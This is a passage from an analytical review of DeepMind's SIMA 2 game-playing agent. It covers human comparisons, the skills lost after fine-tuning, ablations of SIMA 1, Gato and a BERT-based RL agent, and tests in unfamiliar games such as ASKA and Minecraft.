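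The gap between SIMA 2 and human players depends partly on the time limits. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection was slow or the controls were awkward. The team therefore also scored the human players without a limit, as a rough upper bound. SiliconANGLE doesn't specify which condition produced the 71%. If the limits applied, the figure shows how well people do under the agent's conditions but understates what they can do in the games.

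In tasks with several instructions, another difference was that people saw all the steps at the start, while the agent received each one only after completing the previous one. This let people plan ahead but gave them more to remember, so it isn't clear whom the difference favoured.

The team sorted the tasks into eight skill categories. SIMA 2 did substantially better than SIMA 1 across them, but its distance from human players varied:

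| Skill | Examples | SIMA 2 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Use a workbench, talk to a character | Close to human performance |
| Object management | Pick up a tool, drop a stone, buy a chair | Close to human performance |
| Resource gathering | Mine limestone, fish, pick berries | Clearly behind |
| Combat | Hunt a deer, defeat an enemy | Clearly behind |

Combat is hard because the player has to act quickly as well as know what to do. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, the player has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it and react within a fraction of a second. People also found combat difficult under the time limits and scored considerably higher without them.

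In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, New York University professor Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

### Abilities gained from Gemini

Because SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, users can give it goals in forms that SIMA 1 couldn't process. The team presents these abilities through examples:

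| Ability | Published example | Related training on gameplay |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin | None; the gameplay data was in English |
| Emojis | Chops down a tree when given an axe and a tree | None reported |
| Sketches | Finds a tree after seeing a drawing of one, and chops it down | None reported |
| Questions that require exploration | Walks to egg-shaped objects and reports that they are plants containing carbon | Question answering in the bridge data and RL |
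| Long directions | Goes to the second floor, enters a particular room and collects a headset | Sequences of instructions in the bridge data |

SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in other languages is the clearest case of transfer from pretraining. It learned to connect instructions with actions only in English, so its understanding of a French instruction must have come from Gemini. Emojis and sketches probably work similarly. The other two examples are weaker evidence, because SIMA 2 also practised answering questions about its surroundings and following instructions with several steps.

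The team selected these examples and gives no success rates for them. One successful French instruction shows that SIMA 2 can follow French, but not how often it would fail or whether it is as reliable as in English. The same applies to the tomato-coloured house. The scores in the training games come from text instructions, so they are little evidence of how well SIMA 2 follows sketches.

### The cost to Gemini's other skills

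To find out how much of Gemini's general ability survived, the team tested the model after each stage on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Skill | Change after SFT | Change after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The percentages are relative to the original Gemini model:

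change = (new score − original score) / original score.

If the original model answered 60 of 100 science questions correctly, a 19.5% drop would leave about 48. The team doesn't give the original scores, so the losses in percentage points are unknown.

*SIMA 2* calls these losses "only a minor regression". That fairly describes the loss in programming after SFT, but not the others. The finished agent lost nearly a fifth of its science score and more than a seventh of its mathematics score, and a user who needed help with such problems would probably notice.

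The team also writes that RL caused no significant further loss. The average did stay at about −15%, but the loss in programming more than doubled and the loss in science grew slightly, while the mathematics score partly recovered. The team doesn't explain the recovery and gives no margins of error. An AIME exam has only 15 problems, so some of the change could be due to chance.

SIMA 2's losses look small next to the worst cases in related research, though the benchmarks measure different skills. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small vision and language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, only on recordings of robots lowered its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in an image, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so even a model that guessed should get many of them right. A score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable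 answers.

In the same experiment, mixing general questions about images with the robot data in equal amounts did not prevent the damage, so mixing in general data may not by itself explain SIMA 2's better result. *SIMA 2*'s mixture may have worked better because of the model, the type or amount of general data, or the way the actions were written. Mixed data was more successful in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), which found that vision and language models forget general knowledge when further training focuses on reasoning. It preserved that knowledge by training on general data at the same time and adjusting the weight of each objective.

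Writing actions as text may also have helped. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that forgetting occurs because robot data looks so different from pretraining data. They describe a robot's movements in ordinary language, then fine-tune the model with a method that changes it only slightly. This avoided catastrophic forgetting without mixing in any general data. SIMA 2's fixed format for key presses is less like ordinary language, and its team didn't compare the format with any other, so the format's effect on forgetting is unknown.

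None of the three benchmarks measures the abilities SIMA 2 most needs as a game companion, such as understanding images, holding a conversation and following instructions in other languages. The examples show that it kept these abilities to some degree. They may have declined less than its mathematical ability because they are closer to what the agent practised, but the team doesn't report before-and-after scores that would test this.

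### Gemini Pro as instructor

The team built SIMA 2 on Flash-Lite because that model responds quickly enough for real-time play, even though Gemini Pro reasons better. To use both models, the team had Gemini Pro give instructions to SIMA 2.

Gemini Pro works more slowly and acts only once every k steps. On its nth turn it produces an instruction gₙ and a written summary mₙ:

(gₙ, mₙ) = Pro(Vₙ, mₙ₋₁),

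where Vₙ is the recent video and mₙ₋₁ is its own previous summary. SIMA 2 carries out the instruction while Gemini Pro waits for its next turn. The summary works as a memory. If the user made a request ten minutes ago, the video of it may be gone, but Gemini Pro can keep the request by copying it from one summary to the next.

In one demonstration, the pair received a diagram of how to build a campfire. It gathered wood and stone, got a hammer ready, opened the build menu, selected the campfire and placed it. The task required reading the diagram, dividing it into steps and tracking which were finished.

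In another, the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." The pair went left when told to go right, and stayed on the ground when told to jump. Asked to equip the item with the smallest key number, it equipped the one with the largest. When the user later remarked that it had been nice to play, the agent replied that it hadn't enjoyed the game. The pair had applied the rule to a remark as well as to instructions, which was more than the user had asked for, though perhaps in keeping with the joke. The pair also played a version of 21 questions, exploring the world and asking questions to find out which object the user had in mind.

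SIMA 2 alone usually follows the latest instruction and makes less use of what the user said earlier, so these demonstrations show what SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro can do together. The team doesn't report how often the pair succeeds, or whether it outscores SIMA 2 alone on the main tests. The team can replace Gemini Pro with a newer model without retraining SIMA 2, but better instructions wouldn't help with a task such as hunting a deer, where SIMA 2 still has to aim and move in time.

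### Stated limits

The team acknowledges that SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because a longer input would slow its responses.

Fine control and understanding complicated 3D scenes also remain difficult for SIMA 2. These limits matter for robotics, which the team presents as a long-term application. Frederic Besse, an engineer on the project, told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and low-level control of its joints and wheels, according to SiliconANGLE. SIMA 2's training is more relevant to high-level understanding, since pressing W to walk doesn't teach an agent to balance or control a motor.

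DeepMind announced *SIMA 2* in November 2025 but offered it only as a research preview to a small group of academics and game developers. Most researchers therefore have to rely on DeepMind's own tests and choice of examples.

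## Ablations: what language and pretraining add

SIMA 2 combines pretrained knowledge with human recordings, synthetic reasoning and RL, so its overall success rate doesn't show how much each contributes. Ablations of SIMA 1, Gato and an RL agent from 2020 are more informative. The ablations of XLand and AdA are less relevant here because they covered task selection, memory and distillation, and neither agent had language pretraining to remove.

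### SIMA 1 without instructions

Abi Raad and colleagues trained three kinds of altered agent to test the main ingredients of SIMA 1:

| Agent | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| No language | No instructions in training or testing | Recordings of play, pretrained vision |
| No pretraining | An image network trained from scratch replaced SPARC and Phenaki | Recordings of play, instructions |
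| Specialist | Recordings from one environment only | Instructions, pretrained vision |

They tested almost all of the agents after 1.2 million training steps, and trained each altered agent once and the main agent three times.

The agent without language did very poorly in all seven environments and on the separate No Man's Sky tasks, where its success rate was about a third of SIMA 1's. SIMA 1 was therefore using its instructions, and agents couldn't pass most of the tests just by doing what players usually do. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the instruction, explains only part of the difference. SIMA 1 still did significantly better than the agent without language in the three research environments where the researchers switched guidance off.

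This ablation doesn't measure the value of pretrained language, because SIMA 1 learned its language encoding from scratch. An agent with no instruction has to guess what the user wants, so it would do badly however much it knew about the world.

### SIMA 1 without pretrained vision

SIMA 1 did substantially better overall than the agent without pretrained vision, but the benefit varied between environments. The researchers used a *permutation test*, which repeatedly shuffles the task scores between two agents. The resulting p-value estimates how often a difference as large as the real one would arise if the two agents were equally good. Abi Raad and colleagues list one p-value per environment without naming the environments. The table keeps their order, which is presumably the same for both comparisons:

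| Environment | SIMA 1 against no pretraining | SIMA 1 against the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.0002 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, pretrained vision made a significant difference in four of the seven environments. Running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance, and a common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, the difference remains significant in only two environments. The p-values also reflect differences between tasks rather than between training runs, so they don't rule out an unlucky training run for the agent without pretraining.

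Abi Raad and colleagues conclude that "internet-scale knowledge supports grounded learning". The comparison supports this for vision, though it changed more than the pretraining. The researchers had also trained SPARC and Phenaki further on game data, and the replacement lacked this training too and was a different type of network. Using the original networks with random weights would have kept the design constant, but training them as part of the agent had worked badly in early tests.

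Both models also learned from text, SPARC by matching images with captions and Phenaki by generating video from written descriptions. The researchers removed the two together, although early experiments suggested that their benefits were complementary. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much each model contributed, or how much of the benefit came from the text.

### Training on one environment or many

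SIMA 1 also beat the specialists in every environment, by an average of 67%. This figure averages relative gains, so environments where the specialist did badly can affect it strongly. If SIMA 1 raised the success rate from 10% to 25% in one game and from 50% to 55% in another, the relative gains would be 150% and 10%, and their average 80%. Still, all seven p-values are below 0.05, and five are below the corrected threshold.

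Goat Simulator 3 was the one exception to the 1.2 million steps. The researchers had little data for it, so they tested its specialist every 200,000 steps and kept the best version, from step 400,000. This favoured the specialist, so it could only make SIMA 1's advantage look smaller.

SIMA 1 divided its training steps among many environments, so it probably practised less in each one than that environment's specialist did. It must have learned skills in some environments that helped in others. The specialists were good at interactions particular to their own game but weaker at common skills, such as moving around, that an agent can practise in many games. Some WorldLab recordings came from older versions with different dynamics, and Abi Raad and colleagues suggest that varied training made SIMA 1 more robust to such changes. SIMA 1 also learned from more recordings in total, so the comparison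 doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

On Atari, however, broader training lowered performance. Gato reached the average human score in 23 of 51 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, because one network of limited size had to learn every task. But data for these 51 games made up only 9.5% of Gato's training mix, so Gato may instead have trained on them too little, and the comparison doesn't distinguish these explanations.

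A specialist for Meta-World with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, succeeded in 96.6% of attempts across 50 tasks. Its score isn't directly comparable with Gato's, because Gato trained on 45 of the tasks and received extra information from the simulator.

SIMA 1 and Gato may have had different results because SIMA 1's tasks have more in common. All of SIMA 1's environments are 3D worlds where it uses a keyboard and mouse to move, look around and pick things up. Gato's Atari games have less in common with one another, and even less with controlling a robot arm.

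The training method may matter too. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an RL agent that operates ordinary computer software. Training one agent on all the programs at once worked less well than training a specialist for each program. The researchers then combined the specialists into one model, using SFT on the specialists' successful attempts, and trained that model further with RL. The final model outperformed both the agent trained on all the programs at once and the specialists taken together. Gato also learned from specialists' recordings, but it had no RL stage afterwards.

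### Which pretraining data helped Gato

Reed and colleagues removed parts of Gato's pretraining data to see which parts helped it learn new tasks. They held out four tasks and pretrained 364-million-parameter versions of Gato on three datasets. The first contained everything except the held-out tasks, the second only data from the same domain as the held-out task, and the third only text and images, with no control data. They then fine-tuned these versions, and one that started from random weights, on a limited number of demonstrations of each task.

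| Held-out task | Effect of control data | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | All data worked best, followed by data from the same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | The same order, with a smaller but consistent gap | Worse than no pretraining |
| Foraging for apples (DeepMind Lab) | Data from the same domain was enough to approach the maximum score of 19, and other data added nothing visible | Better than no pretraining |
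| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit | No benefit |

In Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ in visuals, controls and strategy. *REGENT* (2024) cites Gato's failure to transfer to an unseen Atari game as an example of a wider problem with generalist agents. The concern is reasonable, though Boxing was the only Atari game in this test.

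Training on text and images helped only with the apple task. The agent sees fairly natural-looking images in that task, so Reed and colleagues think it may have benefited from learning to caption pictures and answer questions about them. The pole and assembly tasks provide no images, and neither requires the agent to understand language. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what language knowledge adds when a user gives instructions.

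Results from the smaller networks may also understate the benefit of pretraining. In a separate test of simulated block stacking, larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to adapt. The version with 79 million parameters did clearly worse than the others, and the one with 364 million overfitted when it had only one demonstration.

The most dramatic result came from the real robot, where the fine-tuned Gato learned to stack a blue object on a green one and a network trained from scratch almost always failed. But Gato's pretraining included about 387,000 successful simulated episodes and 15,000 real ones of stacking red on blue, and the advantage probably came mostly from this closely related practice. Reed and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a version pretrained on text and images but no robot data.

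They do mention a more relevant experiment by other researchers. Li and colleagues built a pretrained language model into a network for household tasks in VirtualHome and for BabyAI, where the agent does receive instructions, and found that this improved generalisation to new tasks.

### Pretrained language in an RL agent

The clearest test of pretrained language combined it with RL. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model pretrained on text would help an agent understand wording it had never practised. They trained agents on instructions generated from templates, then tested them on instructions written by people.

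The agents acted in a simulated 3D room and had two kinds of task:

- In the *reference task*, the instruction was "Find a X", and the room contained two movable objects. The agent earned +1 for lifting the right one more than a metre above the ground and holding it there for five time steps. Lifting the wrong one ended the episode with no reward.
- In the *putting task*, the agent had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray. A wrong object or a wrong place again ended the episode with no reward.

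The reference task used 80 object names, each with at least 12 different 3D models. To collect natural descriptions, Hill and colleagues put 40 people in a virtual room with one object at a time and asked what they had found. The human descriptions contained 557 different words, compared with 82 in the templates. Some descriptions had spelling mistakes, and others misidentified the object, as when one person described a pillow as "a paper". For the putting task, "Put a mug on the tray" became instructions such as "Keep the cup in atub".

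The researchers kept the tasks, the RL algorithm, the image network and the memory the same, and varied only how the agent encoded its instructions. Some agents used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on text. BERT converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. In the most direct comparison, the researchers gave each of these a fixed list of random numbers instead and left the rest of the design unchanged.

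All the agents learned the reference task with template instructions, and a well-trained agent succeeded about 90% of the time. They did not need pretraining on text to learn to find and lift the objects. When human instructions replaced the templates, agents trained without it adapted poorly, while agents with BERT did substantially better than chance.

Hill and colleagues also tested which kind of language knowledge helped. One agent used BERT's basic word representations, which don't depend on the other words in the sentence. It could often handle a simple substitution, such as "Find a vehicle" after training on "Find a car". But after training on "Put the dish on the tray", it failed at "Put a plate on the container". Agents with the full BERT model could handle both kinds of change. Understanding a whole rephrased instruction therefore required a model of how words combine.

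Some of BERT's advantage came from dividing words into smaller pieces, rather than from pretrained knowledge of word meanings. A misspelled word may still contain familiar pieces. When the researchers compared two encoders without pretrained weights, agents were more robust to typed instructions with the encoder that used BERT's pieces than with the one that used whole words. The best agents also trained with artificial typing errors, in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

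Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen during RL. Training a complex policy takes so many updates that BERT would probably have overfitted to the templates and lost the flexibility they wanted. Adding a small trainable layer on top of BERT improved the results further. The SIMA Team had a similar problem when it trained Gemini on gameplay, but it updated the model's weights and mixed in general data to limit forgetting.

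On both tasks, the best agent did as well as people following the same kind of instructions. This comparison used only five people, and some of their failures were due to ambiguous instructions. For example, "Put a toy on the bed" doesn't specify which object to move if all three could be toys. Matching human performance here therefore doesn't mean the agent understood language as well as a person.

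The results show that an agent can apply language knowledge from text to behaviour it has learned through RL. Hermann and colleagues' earlier agent could use only words from its training, whereas an agent with BERT could act on a word it had never received in an instruction. BERT helped the agent recognise new ways to ask for actions it had already practised, such as putting a plate on a tray, but did not teach it those actions.

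### Gemini without game training

The SIMA Team ran the opposite test, keeping the pretrained model and removing the game training. On the programmatic tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and Gemini Pro in 7.0%. *SIMA 2* presents this as evidence that the ability to act in such environments doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images alone.

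The scores may partly reflect the way the models had to respond. Gemini had to write its key presses and mouse movements in a format that the conversion program could read. If it recognised a tree and chose to hold W to walk there, but wrote the command incorrectly, it would fail just as if it had not recognised the tree. The team reports "considerable efforts at prompt engineering" to get the format right, but doesn't say how many failures were due to formatting, poor aim or bad decisions.

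Even with the correct format, the model has to adjust its mouse movements to how far they turn the camera in each game, which a short prompt can't easily teach. Gemini Pro also responds more slowly than Flash-Lite, a disadvantage in games that don't pause. The scores show that prompting alone was not enough to make these models play well through this interface, but they don't measure Gemini's knowledge of the games. Fine-tuning Gemini briefly on the action format, without examples of good play, would help separate gaps in that knowledge from difficulty with the interface.

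The test also can't show how much pretraining contributed to SIMA 2. Let S(p, g) be the success rate, where p is 1 if the agent has pretraining and g is 1 if it has game training. The value of each ingredient, given the other, is then:

value of game training = S(1, 1) − S(1, 0)
value of pretraining = S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)

Flash-Lite's 3.2% is S(1, 0), and SIMA 2's success rate is S(1, 1). The team doesn't report S(0, 1), the score the same network would get if it were trained on the games from random weights. Pretraining would be essential if that score were close to zero, but would add little in the training games if it were close to SIMA 2's, although it might still help with French instructions or unfamiliar worlds.

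### Game agents from other laboratories

Other game agents have combined pretrained models with large amounts of gameplay. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, Peking University and the research group M-A-P, describes an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse. Its developers continued pretraining a general model on more than 500 billion tokens of game recordings, recordings of other AI agents, and text and image data. Gato processed about as many tokens in all of its training. The Game-TARS agent also uses "Sparse Thinking", which is meant to balance depth of reasoning against the amount of computation used.

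*Game-TARS* reports twice the success rate of the previous best system in Minecraft, and better results in first-person shooters than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The shooter comparison has the same weakness as the one with untuned Gemini, because the agents differ in their underlying models and in how they produce actions, as well as in their game training. The results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data, the action format or the way the agent reasons.

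*Lumine* (2025), also from ByteDance, describes how to build agents for open 3D worlds. The SIMA Team groups it with vision-language-action models trained on existing demonstrations. Comparing its scores with SIMA 2's wouldn't isolate the effect of SIMA 2's RL stage either, because the two agents have different base models and training data.

### Why SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 are not an ablation

It is tempting to credit SIMA 2's advantage over SIMA 1 to Gemini, but little of the available evidence separates the effects of the changes between the two agents:

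| Change from SIMA 1 to SIMA 2 | Evidence of its separate effect on success in games |
|---|---|
| A complete Gemini model instead of pretrained vision and language learned from scratch | None for SIMA 2; Hill and colleagues showed that pretrained language helps a smaller RL agent with new wording |
| Synthetic reasoning and dialogue | None |
| RL after imitation | None |
| A different set of training games | None for SIMA 2; SIMA 1 did better than specialists trained on one environment |

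The RL stage would be the easiest to test, because the team already had a version of the agent from before RL. The team compared the versions before and after RL on programming, mathematics and science, where RL had mixed effects. But *SIMA 2* doesn't report how often the agent completed game tasks after SFT alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from RL.

Even a full set of ablations might not show how much each change contributed to the improvement, because some changes depend on others. An agent without pretraining might succeed so rarely that RL would have little to reinforce, so removing pretraining could also remove most of the benefit of RL. The performance drops from separate ablations could then add up to more than the total difference between the two agents.

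To remove pretrained language knowledge from SIMA 2, researchers would have to train its network from random weights and also change its data. Otherwise the network would learn some language from the general data in the mixture, and more from the reasoning, dialogue and labels that Gemini models wrote. With all of this material left out, it would learn only from the recordings and what the human players wrote about them.

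## Tests in games and worlds absent from training

Most of the results so far come from worlds the agents trained in. SIMA 2's 65% success rate, for example, is an average over its ten training worlds. Tests in other worlds show how much an agent's skill depends on practice in a particular game. These tests are harder to interpret for SIMA 2, because Gemini's pretraining data may describe a game that the agent has never played.

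### Four grades of novelty

Researchers call many different tests "held-out". They can be sorted by how much of the world changes:

| What is new | What stays familiar | Tests at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state, a saved position in a known game | Menus, maps, items and rules | SIMA 2's main tests in its training worlds |
| The task | Objects, controls and physics | The held-out tasks of the XLand agent and AdA |
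| The game | Keyboard and mouse, and many conventions of 3D games | SIMA 1 with one environment left out of training; both SIMA agents in ASKA and Minecraft; SIMA 2 in The Gunk |
| The kind of world | Keyboard and mouse, and basic navigation | SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3 |

*SIMA 2* also calls the tests in the training worlds held-out tasks, but the team guarantees only that the saved positions are new. An instruction such as "gather wood" probably occurs many times in the recordings, so many of these tests stay at the first grade.

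### Leaving one environment out of SIMA 1's training

To test SIMA 1 in unfamiliar environments, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a series of extra agents. Each learned from every training environment but one, and the researchers then tested it in the missing one. They compared it with the specialist for that environment, which had trained nowhere else:

relative score = agent's success rate / specialist's success rate.

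The chart in Google DeepMind's announcement gives approximate averages:

| Agent | Practised in the test environment? | Received instructions? | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1, trained on all environments | Yes | Yes | About 165% |
| Specialist | Yes, and nowhere else | Yes | 100% |
| SIMA 1 with the test environment left out | No | Yes | About 90% |
| Agent without language | Yes | No | Just over 30% |

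Google DeepMind summarises the third row by saying the agent did "nearly as well" as one trained on that game. The comparison with the agent without language is at least as informative. That agent had learned from recordings of the test environment, yet the agent new to the game almost always did better, so understanding the instruction helped more than knowing what people usually do in that game.

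The agent new to the game had mostly general skills. It could follow an instruction such as "go down the hill", which means the same in any game with hills. It could also pick up an object of a named colour, because colours look alike across games and most games use the left mouse button to grab things. The specialist was strong at the interactions particular to its own game, so two agents with nearly equal scores could succeed at different tasks.

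A relative score of 90% can still mean a low success rate. If a specialist completes 20% of its tasks, an agent that completes 18% scores 90%. SIMA 1 scored about 165% when it had trained in the same environments, so leaving an environment out of training lowered the average by about 45%.

The average also gives every environment equal weight, so one unusually good result can raise it. A hypothetical agent that scored 200% in one of the seven environments and 72% in each of the others would average about 90%, despite being well behind the specialist in those other six. The actual held-out agent did especially well in WorldLab, and Abi Raad and colleagues give three reasons why that test was easier than the rest. WorldLab's tasks include many general skills, such as recognising objects by colour. WorldLab also runs on the same underlying engine as the other internal research environments.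 Finally, the WorldLab specialist was probably weaker than usual, since some of its recordings came from older versions of the environment.

Some of the environments were also partly familiar to the held-out agents, which used the same pretrained vision models as SIMA 1. The researchers had already tuned those models on images from those environments, so an agent's vision model could have adapted to the graphics of a game in which the agent had never learned to act.

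Goat Simulator 3 was the only one of these games on which the researchers hadn't tuned the vision models. The held-out agent still performed about as well as the specialist, so its success can't have come from familiar graphics alone. This is the cleanest of the tests, but the specialist had relatively little data to learn from, which made it easier to match. The researchers trained each held-out agent only once, so they can't say how much the result for any one game would vary between runs.

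### ASKA and Minecraft

The SIMA Team tested both of its agents in ASKA and Minecraft, two games that neither agent had trained on. SIMA 2's RL stage also excluded both games. ASKA, which became available in an early version in June 2024, is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village and assigns work to its inhabitants. Minecraft is a much older game about mining and building in a world of blocks, and a vast amount of online text and video describes it.

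For Minecraft, the team used 50 tasks from MineDojo, a set of language-based tasks for testing agents. These 50 cover fighting, gathering resources and advancing through the game's sequence of tools. Each task has 15 versions with different worlds, for 750 starting situations. The Minecraft tests check the actual state of the game, while those in ASKA rely on text and other signs on the screen.

| | ASKA | Minecraft |
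|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Mostly basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it | Completed two types of task: harvesting dirt and fighting a spider |
| SIMA 2 | Found a campfire in the distance and used unfamiliar menus | Completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, including gathering coal and logs and fighting zombies |
| SIMA 2's lead in success rate | Over 10 percentage points | Over 10 percentage points |

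*SIMA 2* gives the lead as "over 10%" without specifying whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. It must mean percentage points, at least in Minecraft, where a 10% relative gain would be far too small to match the number of tasks each agent completed.

A category presumably counts as completed if SIMA 2 succeeded in some of the 15 worlds, even if it failed in the others, so its 26 categories (52%) are only an upper limit on its success rate in Minecraft. That rate must be above 10%, given its lead over SIMA 1. SIMA 1's rate can't be above 4%, which it would reach only by succeeding at its two tasks every time.

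These limits rule out some figures in press coverage. The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* reports that SIMA 1 completed 15 to 30% of tasks in the new games and SIMA 2 completed 45 to 75%. SIMA 1 cannot have completed even 15% of tasks in Minecraft if it completed only two of the 50 task types. The reported figures are closer to the agents' scores in the training games and may have come from those games.

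SIMA 1's weakness in ASKA seems to conflict with the earlier finding that it did nearly as well as a specialist in unfamiliar environments. Part of the explanation is that the earlier finding compared SIMA 1 with specialists that often failed themselves, and many of the tasks were as simple as turning or jumping. The vision models may also have adapted to the images of most of those games. They had not adapted to ASKA's images, and the newer tests are stricter.

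In one of the team's examples, SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 both receive the instruction "Find a campfire" in ASKA. SIMA 1 had encountered campfires in other games but struggled to apply the concept to ASKA's graphics. SIMA 2 first outputs a message that it will look around. When a fire appears in the distance, it describes it as a possible campfire, walks over to check, and reports that it has found one. In menus, SIMA 2 reads the on-screen labels to choose the right button.

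### First attempts by human players

The SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, because the expert players from the training games would have been a poor comparison for an agent in an unfamiliar game. These recruits received written instructions about the controls and main mechanics, but no advice on individual tasks.

The team found that people stopped being beginners very quickly. Within two or three tasks, a player could learn how the game worked and how its world was laid out. To keep the comparison fair, the team counted only first attempts:

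| Game | Tasks in the human test | Human success rate on first attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | 16 | About 19% |
| ASKA | 25 | About 32% |

The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial performance in new games is "approaching that of a human" playing them for the first time. The low human scores show that the tasks are hard for a beginner, so an agent can be comparable with one without a high success rate. But the scores are imprecise. They match 3 successes in 16 Minecraft tasks and 8 in 25 ASKA tasks, as if each task was attempted once, although the team doesn't state the number of attempts. If so, one more success would have raised the Minecraft score by about 6 points and the ASKA score by 4.

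The team also warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people and agents failed for different reasons. People were more likely to run out of time, whereas agents tended to explore badly, so a longer time limit might help people more than SIMA 2 even if their success rates were equal.

The SIMA Team's baseline also leaves out people's main advantage because it counts only first attempts, before learning has had much effect. A person improves after a few tasks, but SIMA 2's weights stay fixed during the test and its memory is short. AdA was trained to improve over repeated attempts, and the Adaptive Agents Team could measure how fast it improved.

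Minecraft was also unfamiliar to the recruits and SIMA 2 in somewhat different ways. Neither had played it, but the recruits may have seen it or heard about it, and SIMA 2's base model had probably learned from far more writing about it than any beginner has read.

### Knowledge of the game or skill from other games

SIMA 2 could succeed in a new game by using any knowledge of that game already in Gemini, or motor skills practised in other games. Most tasks need some of both. To gather coal in Minecraft, a player has to recognise coal and know which tool to use, then turn the camera to centre the block and hold down the correct button until it breaks. Text about Minecraft helps with recognising coal and choosing the tool, while practice in games such as Valheim or No Man's Sky helps with controlling the camera and breaking the block.

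Gemini probably contains much more knowledge about Minecraft than about ASKA, which the team describes as "an entirely new setting" for Gemini as well as for the agent. Each explanation leads to a different prediction:

- If SIMA 2 relied mainly on knowledge of the particular game, its advantage over SIMA 1 should be large in Minecraft and small in ASKA.
- If it relied mainly on motor skill, SIMA 1 should also have done fairly well, since it had learned from human play in many of the same games.

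Neither prediction fits the results well. SIMA 2 led by more than 10 points in both games, and SIMA 1 was poor in both. The most likely explanation is that SIMA 2 combined motor skills from other games with knowledge from Gemini, much of it general. A model can recognize a campfire or interpret a button marked "build" without having been trained on text about ASKA. Such general knowledge is a benefit of pretraining, but it isn't prior knowledge of the game.

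However, ASKA is less independent of the training data than this reasoning assumes. Its early version came out 17 months before DeepMind announced SIMA 2, and the team doesn't state when Gemini's training data ends, so the data could include guides, reviews or videos from the game's first months. There would be few of these compared with Minecraft, but even one good guide could explain the main menus.

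ASKA also resembles Valheim, a training game with a similar Norse setting and much the same gathering, crafting and building, so motor skills and habits from Valheim should carry over unusually well. SIMA 1 had also trained on Valheim and still did badly in ASKA, so the resemblance isn't enough for success, but SIMA 2 may have made better use of it.

Comparing the size of SIMA 2's lead in the two games wouldn't settle the matter. The tasks differ in difficulty, as the human scores of 19% and 32% suggest, and the programs that judge success use different evidence. The team thinks that Minecraft's unusual, blocky graphics and a lack of knowledge about the game both held SIMA 1 back. Gemini's broad training on images could have helped SIMA 2 with the graphics even if Gemini contributed no facts about Minecraft.

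The comparison also lacks an important control, because the team tested Gemini without game training only in the ten training environments. Testing the same models in ASKA and Minecraft would show how well an agent can play using its existing knowledge, without keyboard and mouse practice. The scores would probably be low, but a higher score in Minecraft than in ASKA would suggest that knowledge of a particular game matters.

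A disguised version of Minecraft would be a stronger test. Researchers could change the names and appearance of its items and creatures but keep the rules and controls. Coal might become a green crystal called "velt", which the player still has to mine with a pickaxe. If SIMA 2 scored much lower, it must have been using knowledge tied to Minecraft's names and images. If its score hardly changed, general skills would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to disguise a game from the training set, to measure how much strange names and graphics lower the agent's score in a game it knows how to play.

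The *SIMA 2* announcement claims that the agent applies its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another. This may well happen, but the same behaviour could result from Gemini's knowledge that the two words have related meanings. To show that the concept came from playing, the team would have to remove mining from the training games and test whether the agent got worse at harvesting in the new game.

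### Playing the opening of The Gunk

ASKA and Minecraft are open-world games about gathering, crafting and building, like several of SIMA 2's training games. The Gunk, by contrast, is a seven-chapter story about a scavenger who uses a handheld suction device to clean a planet of black and red slime. Its scenes are dark, and the suction device has no equivalent in the training games.

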